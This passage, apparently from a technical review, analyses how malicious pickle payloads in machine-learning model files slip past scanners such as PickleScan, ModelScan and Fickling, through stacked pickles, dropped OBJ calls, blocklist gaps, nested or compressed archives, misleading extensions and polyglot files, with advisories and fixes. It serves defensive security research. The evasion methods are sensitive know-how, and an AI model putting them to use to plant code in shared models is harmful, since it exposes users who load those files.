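Liu and colleagues listed this exception for both PickleScan and ModelScan in 2025, but PickleScan did not fix it until version 1.0.3, in February 2026.

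One of the three exceptions found in the scanners' own pickle code got past all four scanners tested. Each of the other two was handled by at least one scanner.

### Several pickles in one file

A pickle ends at its STOP instruction, but the file can contain more pickles after it. In PyTorch's older file format, the first pickle contains only a magic number, and the model is in a later one. `torch.load` reads the later pickles, so a scanner that examines only the first misses the instructions in the model's pickle.

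Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, describe attacks that take advantage of this, which they call stacked pickles. One of their examples is a test model on Hugging Face. A listing of its first pickle contains just three opcodes:

| Opcode | Effect |
|---|---|
| PROTO | Declares the format version |
| LONG1 | Adds PyTorch's magic number to the stack |
| STOP | Ends the first pickle |

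All three are harmless, and a genuine PyTorch model in the older format starts with the same number. The payload is in a later pickle. A scanner that stopped at the first STOP would miss the payload and have no reason to report an error, because it would have read a complete and valid pickle.

To avoid this, a scanner has to continue after STOP and look for another pickle. It cannot require the rest of the file to consist of pickles, because in PyTorch's older format the model's raw weights follow the last pickle. The scanner therefore has to recognise where the weights begin. If it stops too early, it misses instructions, and if it continues too long, it tries to read weights as opcodes and produces errors for harmless models.

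PickleScan's second release, 0.0.2, released in September 2022, could handle files with several pickles, according to Safety's changelog. Version 0.0.7 corrected the loop that moves from one pickle to the next. Fickling later added support for such files too, according to Safety.

Pradhan and colleagues report that developers patched scanners after the attack became public. The attack compressed part of the payload with Python's `zlib` module and decompressed it during loading, so developers added `zlib` to the blocklist. The patches did not reach every scanner. In Pradhan and colleagues' test, PickleScan detected the model but ModelScan classified it as benign.

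ModelScan grew out of the same code as PickleScan but does not receive PickleScan's fixes automatically. The changelog for ModelScan 0.8.1, which Safety reproduces, includes a change that PickleScan's author, Maitre, had to port from one project to the other. A flaw in the shared code may therefore need two fixes by different teams.

### Function calls that disappear

Fickling simulates the pickle machine, so it does not need the shortcut in PickleScan's STACK_GLOBAL search. It translates the pickle into an equivalent Python program, stored as a syntax tree, a structured version of the source code. Its safety checks examine only that tree, so they cannot detect anything Fickling loses while building it.

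Fickling missed some calls made by OBJ, an older opcode that calls a class to create an object. It handled calls made by REDUCE correctly, storing each one as a new variable in the program it was building and putting a reference to the variable on the stack. For OBJ, it put the call only on the stack. If a later instruction used the object, the call ended up in the finished program. If the next instruction was POP, which discards the top of the stack, Fickling discarded the call as well.

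Python cannot undo a call by discarding its result. With an ordered dictionary as a harmless stand-in, the two programs would diverge as follows:

| Instruction | What Python does | What remains in Fickling's program |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Fetches the class `OrderedDict` | The import |
| OBJ | Calls the class and creates a dictionary | The import, with the call on the stack only |
| POP | Discards the dictionary | The import |
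| NONE and STOP | Returns an empty result | The import and an empty result |

With a dictionary, the lost call has no consequences, but the report to Fickling's maintainers used standard library classes that open a network connection or create a file when called. GitLab's *GHSA-mxhj-88fx-4pcv* (2026) records that all five of Fickling's safety interfaces rated such pickles LIKELY_SAFE or did not flag them. One of these interfaces, which checks pickles automatically whenever a program loads them, let the code run.

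OSV's *GHSA-mxhj-88fx-4pcv* (2026) notes that Fickling still recorded the import, so it continued to detect modules on its blocklist, such as `os` and `subprocess`. A pickle could evade detection only if it hid the call and used a module missing from the blocklist. An allowlist would have blocked any unlisted import, whether or not the call was visible.

A comment in Fickling's REDUCE code had already described the risk that a call saved only to the stack might never reach the finished program, which is what happened with OBJ. The maintainers' fix makes Fickling behave more like CPython, the standard version of Python, for OBJ and two related opcodes. Those two had the same mistake but were harder to exploit because they create an object without running all of its setup code.

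An earlier flaw in Fickling hid dangerous imports from its safety checks. Python programs can use built-in functions such as `dict` without an import statement, so Fickling left imports from the built-in module out of its output to make it easier to read. But that module also contains dangerous functions, including `__import__`, which can load any other module, and Fickling ran its safety checks after dropping these imports. According to OSV's *GHSA-h4rm-mm56-xf63* (2026), Fickling now includes imports for dangerous built-in functions and still omits them for harmless ones.

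### The dispute over BUILD

Three other reports about Fickling involve the BUILD opcode, and here the reporters and the maintainers disagree about what went wrong.

BUILD restores an object's saved state, such as the settings of a model's layer. Fickling represents it as a call to the object's `__setstate__` method, which affects Fickling's safety check for unused variables. Nearly every object in a benign pickle becomes part of the final model, while a malicious pickle often calls a function for its side effects and leaves the returned value unused. An unused result is therefore a useful but weak warning sign, because a later instruction can easily use the result without changing what the call did.

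The first report, from December 2025, describes a pickle that makes a dangerous call and then applies BUILD to the result. Fickling counted the result as used and rated the pickle LIKELY_SAFE. The reporter blamed the unused-variable check. In their assessment, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-R7V6-MFHQ-G3M2* (2025), the maintainers instead blamed the blocklist for omitting Python's `pty` module. They fixed the flaw by adding the module to the list.

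A second report, in OSV's *GHSA-mhc9-48gj-9gp3* (February 2026), gave a longer explanation. Fickling treated names from any standard library module as likely safe, so its main check for dangerous calls skipped them. For modules not on the blocklist, only the unused-variable check remained, and BUILD defeated it. The reporter found 15 modules that could be used this way and proposed trusting only a short list of safe modules instead of the whole standard library. The maintainers replied that REDUCE and BUILD were "not at fault" and added the modules to the blocklist.

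The third report, from March 2026, describes using BUILD to read files through Fickling's own loading function. *GHSA-r48f-3986-4f9c* (2026) names `linecache`, `difflib` and `gc` as further modules missing from the blocklist. The maintainers again extended the list. According to the advisory, they also cited their security policy, which does not count bypasses of the unused-variable check as security issues.

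The evidence supports the maintainers on where the error lay. The program that Fickling produced in the second report shows the dangerous calls with the right functions and arguments, so Fickling had read the pickle as Python would, but its safety check was too lenient. Under the definition of parser differentials used here, the OBJ flaw qualifies and the BUILD flaws do not, because only the OBJ flaw left the call out of S(*f*), what the scanner reads.

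The reporters are right about the practical problem, however. Each fix blocked the modules in the latest report, and within weeks someone had found others. Fickling's developers at Trail of Bits had argued in September 2025 that a blocklist could not keep up with Python's libraries. The LIKELY_SAFE rating comes with a warning not to unpickle files from untrusted sources, but Fickling's command-line check exits with code 0 for files with that rating, so a script that reads only the exit code will accept them.

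The labels in vulnerability databases do not reliably separate the two problems. The OBJ flaw is correctly labeled "Interpretation Conflict", and the February report on BUILD is correctly labeled "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". But the magic-number flaw also has the second label, even though it arose because PickleScan and PyTorch read the same pickle differently. Someone who counted parser differentials by label would miss it.

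### Versions with the fixes

Most of these flaws have a fix in a known version of PickleScan or Fickling:

| Flaw | Program | Fixed in | Date of release or advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken stream discards earlier findings | PickleScan | Probably 0.0.19 | 29 January 2025 |
| No support for 7z archives | PickleScan | 0.0.20 | 12 February 2025 |
| STACK_GLOBAL search skips the first instruction | PickleScan | 0.0.27 | 10 August 2025 |
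| Magic number must be written out | PickleScan | 1.0.3 | 16 February 2026 |
| Call followed by BUILD, with `pty` | Fickling | 0.1.6, through the blocklist | 15 December 2025 |
| Built-in imports missing from the program | Fickling | 0.1.7 | 9 January 2026 |
| OBJ call disappears | Fickling | 0.1.8 | 24 February 2026 |
| Call followed by BUILD, with other modules | Fickling | 0.1.8, through the blocklist | 25 February 2026 |

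PickleScan 1.0.3 and Fickling 0.1.8 are therefore the oldest versions with all the fixes in the table. The March 2026 additions to Fickling's blocklist came after the fixes in 0.1.8.

It is less clear whether ModelScan has fixed these flaws. Liu and colleagues found that version 0.8.5 had the STACK_GLOBAL, magic-number and unknown-opcode exceptions. The STACK_GLOBAL advisory lists ModelScan as affected, but OSV's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) gives a fixed version only for PickleScan. An update to PickleScan therefore doesn't show that the same flaw has been fixed in ModelScan.

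## What happens when the pickle sits inside another format?

Many model files wrap the pickle in other formats. A file may be a zip archive that contains a second zip archive, with the pickle inside that. The loader opens each layer in turn, while the user sees a single function call. If the scanner cannot open one of the layers, it cannot examine the pickle's opcodes, however good its pickle parser and blocklist are.

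Liu and colleagues give three reasons for the layers. A model often needs configuration files as well as weights, so frameworks bundle them in an archive. Weights take up a lot of space, so some libraries compress them. Libraries also keep code for old formats so that people can still open old models.

### How Liu and colleagues found 22 paths

Liu and colleagues looked for routes from loading functions to pickle, starting with the file formats in Protect AI's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws in model files. For each library, they listed the documented loading functions and used CodeQL, a tool for querying source code, to trace the functions they call. A library became a candidate if any chain of calls ended at `pickle.load` or one of its variants.

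After the first scans, Liu and colleagues added some loading functions as end points. `torch.load`, for example, eventually calls pickle, so any library that calls `torch.load` can reach pickle. This let the CodeQL search follow chains from one library into another. The search found chains in five libraries, and the team reviewed the others by hand in case it had missed any.

A call chain shows that a function can reach pickle, but not what kind of file would trigger the call. Liu and colleagues therefore read the code along each chain to find steps that unpack, decompress or decode data. They then built test files to confirm that the loader ran the pickle. They found some paths, such as the one through PyTorch's tar format, only by reading the code closely.

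The result was 22 paths in seven categories. A path here is the sequence of layers a loader opens before it unpickles anything. The table includes TorchServe, a program that runs PyTorch models on a server and that Liu and colleagues count as part of PyTorch.

| Layers, from the outside in | Paths | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch |
| One archive | 2 | Zip in NumPy, PyTorch and Keras; tar in PyTorch and NeMo |
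| Compression | 6 | Joblib |
| Compression, archive | 1 | TorchServe |
| Archive, compression | 6 | NeMo |
| Archive, archive | 4 | TorchServe, Keras, NeMo |
| Compression, archive, archive | 2 | TorchServe |

A zipped NumPy file, a PyTorch checkpoint and a Keras file share one path in the table. Counting each library separately gives a total of 28. The separate count matters because a scanner can support a path for one library but not for another. For example, ModelScan could scan a zipped PyTorch checkpoint but not a pickle in a Keras archive.

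The 22 paths are less varied than they look, because they use only eight kinds of wrapper: zip, tar and six compression formats. Most of the paths come from combining these wrappers. For example, NeMo can pass a file from its tar archive to Joblib, which adds six paths. A scanner would not need a separate rule for each path if it could open all eight wrappers and repeat the process on whatever it found inside. It would also have to recognise NumPy's array files, which have a header before the pickle.

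### Joblib's compressed files

Joblib is a Python library for saving large objects. The documentation for scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, lists Joblib as one way to save a model, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

A Joblib file is normally a pickle that scanners can read. But the function that saves it can also compress the data with zlib, gzip, bz2, lzma, xz or lz4. The compressed bytes no longer look like a pickle, and Liu and colleagues found that scanners did not recognise them. `joblib.load` decompresses and unpickles the data in one call, so the user loads a compressed file exactly like an uncompressed one.

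In the notation used earlier, L(*f*) contains the pickle and S(*f*) is empty. The file does not have to be damaged or unusual, since honest users produce the same format to save disk space. Supporting these formats should not be difficult because Python's standard library can decompress all of them except lz4.

### PyTorch's retired tar format

PyTorch can no longer save models as tar archives, but `torch.load` can still open them. Liu and colleagues found that `torch.load` treats a tar archive as a model if it contains files named `storages`, `tensors` and `pickle`. All three files contain pickles.

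Tar does not compress its entries, so the pickles are in the file unchanged. But a tar archive begins with the name of its first entry, and a scanner that starts disassembling there will not get a sensible list of opcodes. Someone writing a scanner for current checkpoints, which are zip archives, has no obvious reason to make it try tar.

Liu and colleagues tested this path on PyTorch 2.5.0, in which `torch.load` still unpickled without restrictions by default. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, built a similar archive and loaded it with weights-only mode turned off. They probably used PyTorch 2.13.0, since they took a list of safe imports from that version. The old code therefore still works, but an attack like theirs now works only if the user has turned off weights-only mode.

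### A NumPy archive inside a Keras archive

A `.keras` file is a zip archive containing a model's configuration and weights. Keras could store the weights in NumPy's `.npz` format, which is also a zip archive. *Bloscpack* (2014), a paper on storing numerical data, describes it as a zip file of `.npy` files. (Liu and colleagues call it a tar archive in their text, but their table correctly lists it as zip.)

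An `.npy` file usually holds raw numbers, but NumPy arrays can also contain arbitrary Python objects, which NumPy saves as a pickle. A scanner therefore had to open the outer zip archive, open the inner one, and then detect that one of the arrays was stored as a pickle.

NumPy's loader does not unpickle arrays by default, but a program can enable this with the `allow_pickle` setting, as Keras had done. After Liu's co-author Peng Zhou reported the problem, Keras 3.9.0 disallowed pickled objects in `.npz` model files. Weights are numbers, so the change should not affect ordinary models. It also protects users whose scanners cannot open the inner archive.

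A few months later, Keras had another path to pickle. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* describes a flaw in versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, in a class that lets a Keras model include a PyTorch module. The model's `config.json` file stored the module's binary data as base64 text. Keras decoded the text and passed the result to `torch.load` with weights-only mode off, even if the user had turned on Keras's own safe mode.

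A scanner that only opened archives would have missed this pickle, because it was a long string in a text file. Keras could also load the same files unzipped from a Hugging Face repository, with no archive to open. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, reported the flaw on 30 July 2025, and Keras published a fix two weeks later. The path is not among the 22, which shows that such a list can quickly become incomplete.

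### Two routes through a NeMo archive

NeMo is NVIDIA's toolkit for building speech and language models. NVIDIA's *Checkpoints* describes a `.nemo` file as a tar archive that bundles the configuration, the weights and other files, such as tokenizer data.

Liu and colleagues found two routes from this archive to pickle. In the main one, NeMo unpacks the tar archive and passes the weights to `torch.load`. The weights can be a zip archive or one of PyTorch's old tar archives, so the scanner may need to open an archive inside an archive.

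The second route is in a NeMo speech recognition class that combines several models. A setting in the configuration leads NeMo to load a file with `joblib.load`, which accepts any of the six compression formats. A scanner that checked only the weights would miss that file. The scanner could try to interpret the configuration as NeMo does, but scanning every file in the archive is simpler and doesn't depend on which ones NeMo will use.

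### When the user has to unpack the file

On all of these paths, the standard loader opens every layer itself. In the nullifAI case, the victim had to unpack the 7z archives, so a scanner's lack of 7z support was a coverage gap rather than a parser differential with `torch.load`.

Unpacking a 7z archive leaves an ordinary model file on disk, which a scanner can examine before anyone loads it. `joblib.load` decompresses and unpickles a compressed Joblib file in one call, so the scanner has to handle the compression itself.

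Some files can fall into either group, depending on how the user loads them. NVIDIA's documentation explains how to unpack a `.nemo` archive with the standard `tar` command to inspect or edit its contents. A user who does this can scan the weights before loading them separately, but a user who calls NeMo's own loader cannot.

A scanner on a public site should therefore open every layer that any common loader would open. Support for 7z is a useful addition but a lower priority, since a file that loads in one step needs less help from the victim than one that takes several.

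### What the maintainers replied

Liu and colleagues reported several of the paths to the projects concerned. The Keras team accepted the report and removed its path, but the TorchServe team replied that PyTorch files inside a `.mar` archive, TorchServe's zip-based format, were an intentional feature.

NVIDIA fixed the Joblib route by restricting which classes `joblib.load` could load. It agreed that the `torch.load` route was also a valid problem, but wrote that "we are currently unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable". It added the issue to a register of accepted risks, to be reconsidered after a year. PyTorch's safer default, weights-only mode, did not solve the problem because NeMo explicitly switches it off.

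These answers mostly follow from how much legitimate models depend on each path. Keras could refuse pickled arrays with little disruption, and NVIDIA could limit Joblib to the classes that a specialised feature needed. But TorchServe exists to run PyTorch models, and NeMo uses `torch.load` for the weights themselves. Liu and colleagues conclude that patches to the loaders cannot close every path and that scanners remain necessary. That is fair for TorchServe, but the Keras fix was more dependable than any scanner rule would have been.

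NVIDIA has since changed its `torch.load` code. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting nemo-toolkit package* (2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in March 2026, in how NeMo loaded `.nemo` files, `.ckpt` files and imported weights. Version 2.6.2 fixed it, and OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2674* (2026) lists all earlier versions as affected. The description matches the route that NVIDIA had deferred addressing, but Snyk credits a different researcher and doesn't mention the earlier report.

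### Support in current scanners

In Liu and colleagues' original test, 19 of the 22 paths got past all four scanners. Protect AI later upgraded its online scanner to cover some of them, but the open-source scanners appear to have improved less.

Qin and colleagues rebuilt seven of the paths for their 2026 paper: PyTorch's tar format and the six kinds of compressed Joblib file. All seven files still loaded and ran a harmless test command. The researchers then tried the latest versions of PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling, but none produced a valid verdict on any of the files.

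This is a failure to scan rather than a clean verdict, so a system that blocks any file it can't scan would have blocked all seven. It would also block harmless compressed Joblib files. Qin and colleagues don't record whether each scanner reported an error or simply skipped the file, which matters for a script that acts on exit codes.

A nested archive could be worse for the defender. A scanner might open the outer archive, examine the entries it recognises, ignore the inner archive and finish normally. Unless the scanner reports what it ignored, the defender won't know that a pickle in the inner archive went unchecked.

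*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for ModelAudit, another open-source scanner. The study's 170 test files included ten pickles in containers, and ModelAudit completed its analysis of every file. The study sorted the files into 145 groups, and ModelScan reached no result for 78 of them. The study doesn't identify the container formats, so it is unclear how many of the 22 paths ModelAudit covers. ModelAudit's warnings were also imprecise, since it raised them on 60 of the 65 harmless groups.

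Pradhan and colleagues report that six of eight current defences detected a sample from Liu and colleagues' work. But the sample they show is a plain pickle, so it tests the defences' blocklists more than their ability to open the formats wrapped around a pickle.

### Letting the loader do the unpacking

Qin and colleagues propose that a scanner leave the unpacking to the real loading function, such as `joblib.load` or `torch.load`. Their scanner, DITTO, runs that function and intercepts its call to unpickle the data. DITTO then sends the pickle to its own simulator, which follows the opcodes and records imports and function calls without carrying out the dangerous ones.

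DITTO doesn't need to imitate each library's unpacking code, and an update to the library automatically changes what DITTO reads. It finished scanning all 1,051 models in Qin and colleagues' benchmark, including the seven that had stopped the other scanners. Unpacking and simulation took less than 0.2 seconds per model on average. The total was about four seconds, most of which a language model spent judging the results.

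DITTO still has to choose the right loader. It normally uses the file extension, which can be wrong, but a user can name the loader instead. Naming the loader works for someone who knows how they will open the model, but a hosting site would have to run several loaders on the same file to get the same protection.

The approach also runs the library's unpacking code on an untrusted file. Qin and colleagues assume the library is trustworthy, but trustworthy code can still have flaws. For example, according to Keras, version 3.12.1 fixed a flaw in its model file editor that could let a file cause a denial of service, and version 3.14.1 blocked links from a model's HDF5 data to outside files. A cautious operator would therefore run such a scanner in an isolated environment with limited memory and no access to other data.

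### The cost of opening every layer

Any scanner that unpacks files is vulnerable to some degree to decompression bombs, which are small files that expand to an enormous size. The method used in zip, gzip and zlib can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10 MB file could expand to 10 GB. A second compressed layer inside the first can multiply the expansion again.

An individual's unconfirmed report on Hugging Face describes a related attack on Joblib itself, using a compressed file with a false length in its header. Joblib 1.5.0 reportedly reserves memory based on that length without checking it, which can crash the program. A scanner that used Joblib to decompress the file could crash in the same way.

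Scanning can take a lot of computation even when a file isn't malicious. Unlike a zip archive, a compressed tar archive has no central index of its contents, so the scanner must decompress everything before the pickle to reach it, then continue to the end of the archive to check for others.

Scanners therefore need limits on how much data they decompress, how long they spend and how many layers they open. The layer limit can be quite low. None of the 22 paths has more than three layers around the pickle, because each loader opens a fixed sequence of formats and does not keep unpacking whatever it finds. A limit of four or five archive and compression layers would not stop a scanner from reaching the pickle on any of these paths.

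Size limits are harder to set, since genuine models can be very large. An attacker can also pad the file with harmless data so that the payload falls beyond the limit. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues tested how scanners handle this. The safe response is to report the scan as incomplete, as ModelAudit's standalone pickle scanner does when it reaches its own limits. If a scanner instead returned a clean verdict for the part it had read, the limit would create a new parser differential.

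## How do file names and types mislead a scanner?

A scanner needs to know a file's type to choose a parser. It can determine the type from the file's name, usually the extension after the last dot, or from its contents. `torch.load` checks the contents, so if the scanner relies on the name, an attacker can make it use the wrong parser by renaming the file.

### Extensions and signatures

A scanner can check a file's extension almost instantly, but nothing guarantees that the extension matches the file's contents. PyTorch's documentation describes `.pt` and `.pth` as a convention. The same extension can also cover different formats. PyTorch's documentation uses `.pt` for the output of `torch.package`, which bundles a model with its code in a separate kind of zip archive that also depends on pickle.

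An extension typical of pickle files doesn't prove that a file contains a pickle, either. Qin and colleagues collected files with 13 extensions that often indicate pickle from popular Hugging Face repositories. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 1,266 of them, so the team checked those files in other ways, such as loading PyTorch files in an isolated container, and found that 580 didn't need pickle.

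To identify a file by its contents, a program usually looks for a signature, a fixed series of bytes that marks the format. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) gives the example of `file`, a Linux and BSD utility that recognises many binary formats this way. Other tools estimate the type with a model trained on sample files. This works well for sorting files that weren't made to deceive, but an attacker can deliberately make an unusual file.

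Pickle is hard to recognise by signature because the opcode that declares the version is optional. A test for that opcode can also miss pickles if it accepts too few versions. CredSweeper, a tool that searches files for leaked credentials, accepts data as a pickle only if it declares version 3, 4 or 5. PyTorch saves models with version 2 by default, so a model scanner with the same test would skip the `data.pkl` in an ordinary checkpoint.

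Even for zip, which has clear signatures, PyTorch and Python use different tests. Python's test could mistake a model for a zip archive if the model's weights happened to contain the signature, so PyTorch's developers wrote a stricter one, according to PyTorch's *Manually implement `is_zipfile`*. PyTorch's test checks only the start of the file, which a comment in the source code justifies by assuming that PyTorch saved the file. That assumption is reasonable for a loader but not for a scanner.

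### A plain pickle with a PyTorch extension

CVE-2025-10155, the file name flaw in JFrog's report, arose because PickleScan used both methods in the wrong order. The code in GitHub's *Picklescan Bypass is Possible via File Extension Mismatch* (2025) shows that PickleScan checked the extension first. It sent files with PyTorch extensions to its PyTorch parser and those with NumPy extensions to its NumPy parser. It looked at a file's contents only if the file had neither kind of extension, and then chose between zip, 7z and plain pickle.

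JFrog demonstrated the flaw with a known malicious pickle:

1. Under its original name, `model.pkl`, PickleScan treated the file as a plain pickle and reported a dangerous import of `exec`.
2. JFrog copied the file to `model.bin` without changing its contents.
3. PickleScan's list of PyTorch extensions included `.bin`, so PickleScan used its PyTorch parser.
4. The parser failed because the file was a plain pickle and lacked PyTorch's magic number.
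5. PickleScan returned an error without trying its plain pickle parser.
6. `torch.load` ignored the name, identified the file from its contents and ran the pickle.

JFrog writes that the model loads successfully. PyTorch may instead stop with an error when it finds no magic number, but it has to unpickle the file's first pickle to check for one, so the payload has run by then. Weights-only mode would prevent the payload from running by refusing to import `exec`.

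The CVE entry, GCVE's *PickleScan Security Bypass Using Misleading File Extension* (2025), describes the pickle as "incorrectly considered safe", but in JFrog's test PickleScan reported an error rather than a clean result.

GitHub's advisory recommends scanning every file as a plain pickle, whether or not the PyTorch parser succeeds, but its suggested patch tries the other parsers only if the PyTorch parser fails to find a valid magic number. The patch is enough for a renamed pickle, but not for a file that is valid in two formats.

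### Files marked "not a pickle"

On Hugging Face, a misleading name could produce a more reassuring result than an error. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, researchers at Politecnico di Milano uploaded the same malicious pickle under several names, with the site's permission. PickleScan's result depended on the extension:

| Extension | PickleScan's result on Hugging Face |
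|---|---|
| `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.h5`, `.onnx` | Malicious pickle |
| `.json`, `.skops`, `.keras` | "not a pickle" |

A pickle with the wrong extension is dangerous only if some program will unpickle it, and the researchers had found that the Skops library would. Skops saves scikit-learn models in its own zip-based format, which its developers designed as a safer alternative to pickle. It loaded a model when a user created a model card, a page describing the model. If the file wasn't a valid zip archive, Skops silently switched to `joblib.load`, whatever the extension. A pickle named as a `.skops` file could therefore run its payload. Skops 0.13.0 fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-54886, by requiring the user's permission before it uses Joblib.

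Hugging Face labels a file with the most severe result from any of its scanners. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners both flagged the disguised pickle, so the site labelled it "Unsafe" despite PickleScan's mistake.

Hugging Face labeled two genuine `.skops` archives "Safe", although they contained exploits for other flaws in Skops. None of the scanners supported the format, so none could check the archives for this kind of attack. PickleScan returned "not a pickle", JFrog's scanner returned "not a model", and ClamAV and Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue". A site should show an unsupported format as unscanned, especially since users may rely on the label. In the same researchers' survey, 39 of 53 practitioners said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a site with scanners.

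A newer test of other scanners had better results. Lan and colleagues renamed malicious pickles from five groups, using `.txt`, `.py`, `.bin` or no extension, and ran ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling on them. The result didn't change in any of the 15 comparisons. However, a scanner that failed on a file under every name would also count as consistent, and ModelScan reached no verdict on 48 of the study's 70 malicious groups.

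### A second pickle inside the checkpoint

Before version 0.0.22, PickleScan also used file extensions such as `.pkl` to decide which entries in a checkpoint archive to scan. Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1889*, which also credits Trevor Madge with the discovery, describes a checkpoint with an extra pickle named `config.p`. PickleScan skipped that entry because `.p` was not on its list of extensions.

Normally, `torch.load` would skip it as well, because it unpickles only `data.pkl`. GitHub's *PyTorch Model Files Can Bypass Pickle Scanners via Unexpected Pickle Extensions* (2025) explains how an attacker can make it read the second pickle. `torch.load` has an optional parameter, `pickle_file`, that names the pickle to read in an archive. The attacker changes `data.pkl` so that unpickling it calls `torch.load` again on the same checkpoint, with `pickle_file` set to `config.p`. The second call unpickles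 `config.p`, which contains the payload.

PickleScan examined `data.pkl`, including its import of `torch.load`, but its blocklist evidently didn't cover that import, since the advisory recommends adding it. The attack therefore needed a gap in the blocklist as well as a parser differential. In the notation used earlier, the call to `torch.load` was in both S(*f*) and L(*f*), while the payload in `config.p` was only in L(*f*).

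The attack would probably fail if the user had saved the checkpoint under another name or in another folder, because the second call has to include the file's location. Weights-only mode should also stop it. The second call switches that mode off for itself, but if the first call is restricted, it should refuse to import `torch.load` when it reads `data.pkl`, so the second call would never happen.

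When the attack does work, the scanner misses the malicious content without reporting an error, which is worse for a defender than a failed scan. Yet this flaw has a lower severity score, with NVD's *CVE-2025-1889 Detail* showing 5.3 from Sonatype, than the renamed pickle, which causes a scan error and got 9.3 from JFrog. An operator who already blocks files whose scans fail is at greater risk from the flaw scored 5.3.

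### Eight kinds of PyTorch file

A scanner that ignores file names still has to distinguish between PyTorch formats. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* lists eight that Fickling can identify. Four of these are TorchScript formats, which `torch.load` passes to another loader.

| Trail of Bits' name | Contents | Does `torch.load` parse it, according to Trail of Bits? |
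|---|---|---|
| PyTorch v0.1.1 | Tar archive with `sys_info`, `pickle`, `storages` and `tensors` | Yes |
| PyTorch v0.1.10 | Several pickles in a row | Yes |
| TorchScript v1.0 | Zip archive with `model.json` | No |
| TorchScript v1.1 | Zip archive with `model.json` and `attributes.pkl` | No |
| TorchScript v1.3 | Zip archive with `data.pkl` and `constants.pkl` | No |
| TorchScript v1.4 | Zip archive with `data.pkl`, `constants.pkl` and a `version` entry of 2 or higher | Yes |
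| PyTorch v1.3 | Zip archive with `data.pkl` | Yes |
| PyTorch model archive | Zip archive with Python code and pickles | No, but TorchServe does |

"PyTorch v1.3" is the current checkpoint format. Fickling includes retired formats that `torch.load` can't parse because other programs may still open them.

The descriptions of PyTorch file formats overlap, so a TorchScript v1.4 archive also matches the descriptions of TorchScript v1.3 and PyTorch v1.3. A scanner that checks for PyTorch v1.3 first and stops at the first match will find `data.pkl`, identify the archive as an ordinary checkpoint and possibly never read `constants.pkl`, which is also a pickle.

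Reading every pickle in an archive is safer for a scanner than copying `torch.load`'s rule, because the result doesn't depend on identifying the archive's type correctly. That rule, from PyTorch's *Detect TorchScript archives in torch.load*, treats an archive with `constants.pkl` as TorchScript.

PyTorch also has formats that aren't on this list. Debian's *file_format.h*, a copy of a PyTorch source file, shows how PyTorch's mobile loader distinguishes zip archives from Flatbuffer files, which store data in a compact binary format. The loader looks for Flatbuffer's signature a few bytes into the file. According to a comment in the code, a zip archive should never match because it has different kinds of values at that position. This reasoning works because both formats restrict the same bytes. Pickle and zip don't, so one file can be both.

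### Files with two valid readings

A polyglot is a file that is valid in two or more formats. A harmless example is a file that starts with the pickle of the pair (1, 2) and continues with a zip archive containing a shopping list. Python's `pickle.load` is designed to stop at the STOP opcode, so it returns the pair and ignores the archive. Many zip readers are designed to accept extra data before an archive, so they ignore the pickle and find the shopping list.

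Trail of Bits used Fickling to create a similar file from two PyTorch formats, a series of old-style pickles and a model archive. `torch.load` would read the pickles because the file doesn't start with a zip signature, while TorchServe would open the archive. An attacker could put a harmless model in one format and a malicious one in the other, and a scanner that reads only the harmless model would report the file as clean. (Trail of Bits also made polyglots with safetensors, a model format without pickle, through a flaw that has since been resolved.)

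For the test file, Fickling's format check reports PyTorch v0.1.10 as the most likely format and adds that the file could also be a valid PyTorch model archive. A script that reads only the first result would miss the archive. A defender should scan both models, because the check doesn't show which program will open the file or whether either model is malicious.

There is little evidence on how well scanners handle polyglots. Lan and colleagues' test set had ten groups of malicious polyglots, and ModelAudit flagged all ten. But it also flagged nearly all of the harmless groups, so it may have been responding to a feature common to both rather than detecting the hidden payload.

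### What the fixes cost

**Checking the contents first** is fast, since most signatures are near the start or end of a file. It handles simple renaming and causes few false alarms by itself. However, the scanner's test has to agree with the loader's, as the two zip tests show. For a polyglot, the scanner also has to keep checking after the first match.

**Trying every parser that accepts the file** covers polyglots and makes the order of the tests unimportant, but it takes longer. Lan and colleagues measured a median of 0.06 seconds per file for Fickling, 0.96 for ModelAudit and 14.3 for ModelScan, so running all three in turn would take about 15 seconds per file. They didn't record the hardware, and their times include starting each program. A single scanner with several parsers would start only once and should be much faster.

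Using more parsers can also produce more warnings if any one of them can raise a warning. In Lan and colleagues' study, combining the scanners made no difference either way because ModelAudit alone already flagged nearly everything.

The scanner also needs a rule for parsers that fail. If a file has a zip signature but the zip parser fails, the scanner should report an error even if another parser found nothing wrong, because the loader may still be able to open the file. The scanner can't treat every parser failure as a scan error, because a plain pickle always fails to parse as a zip archive.

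GitHub's first recommendation for the `config.p` flaw was to **scan every entry in an archive, whatever its name**. Most entries in a checkpoint are blocks of weights, which the scanner can usually reject quickly. Only 68 of the 256 possible byte values are pickle opcodes, so if weights were random bytes, nearly three quarters of the blocks would fail at the first byte. Python would stop there too, so the scanner can safely ignore these blocks. A few blocks will get further by chance, and the scanner may then report an error or a meaningless import in a harmless model.

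Scanning more real pickles also creates more chances for ordinary false alarms. In one test by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25%).

GitHub's other recommendations have narrower problems. It suggests looking for pickle's signature in each entry, but its example covers only version 5 of the format, so it would miss PyTorch's usual version 2. It also suggests blocking `torch.load` and `functools.partial`, a standard Python helper that the demonstration used to prepare the second call. Blocking `torch.load` should cause few false alarms, since a harmless checkpoint rarely needs to load another one. `functools.partial` has many legitimate uses, so blocking it could flag harmless models. Searching for calls that set `pickle_file` would be more precise, but the scanner would have to work out each call's arguments as well as the imports.

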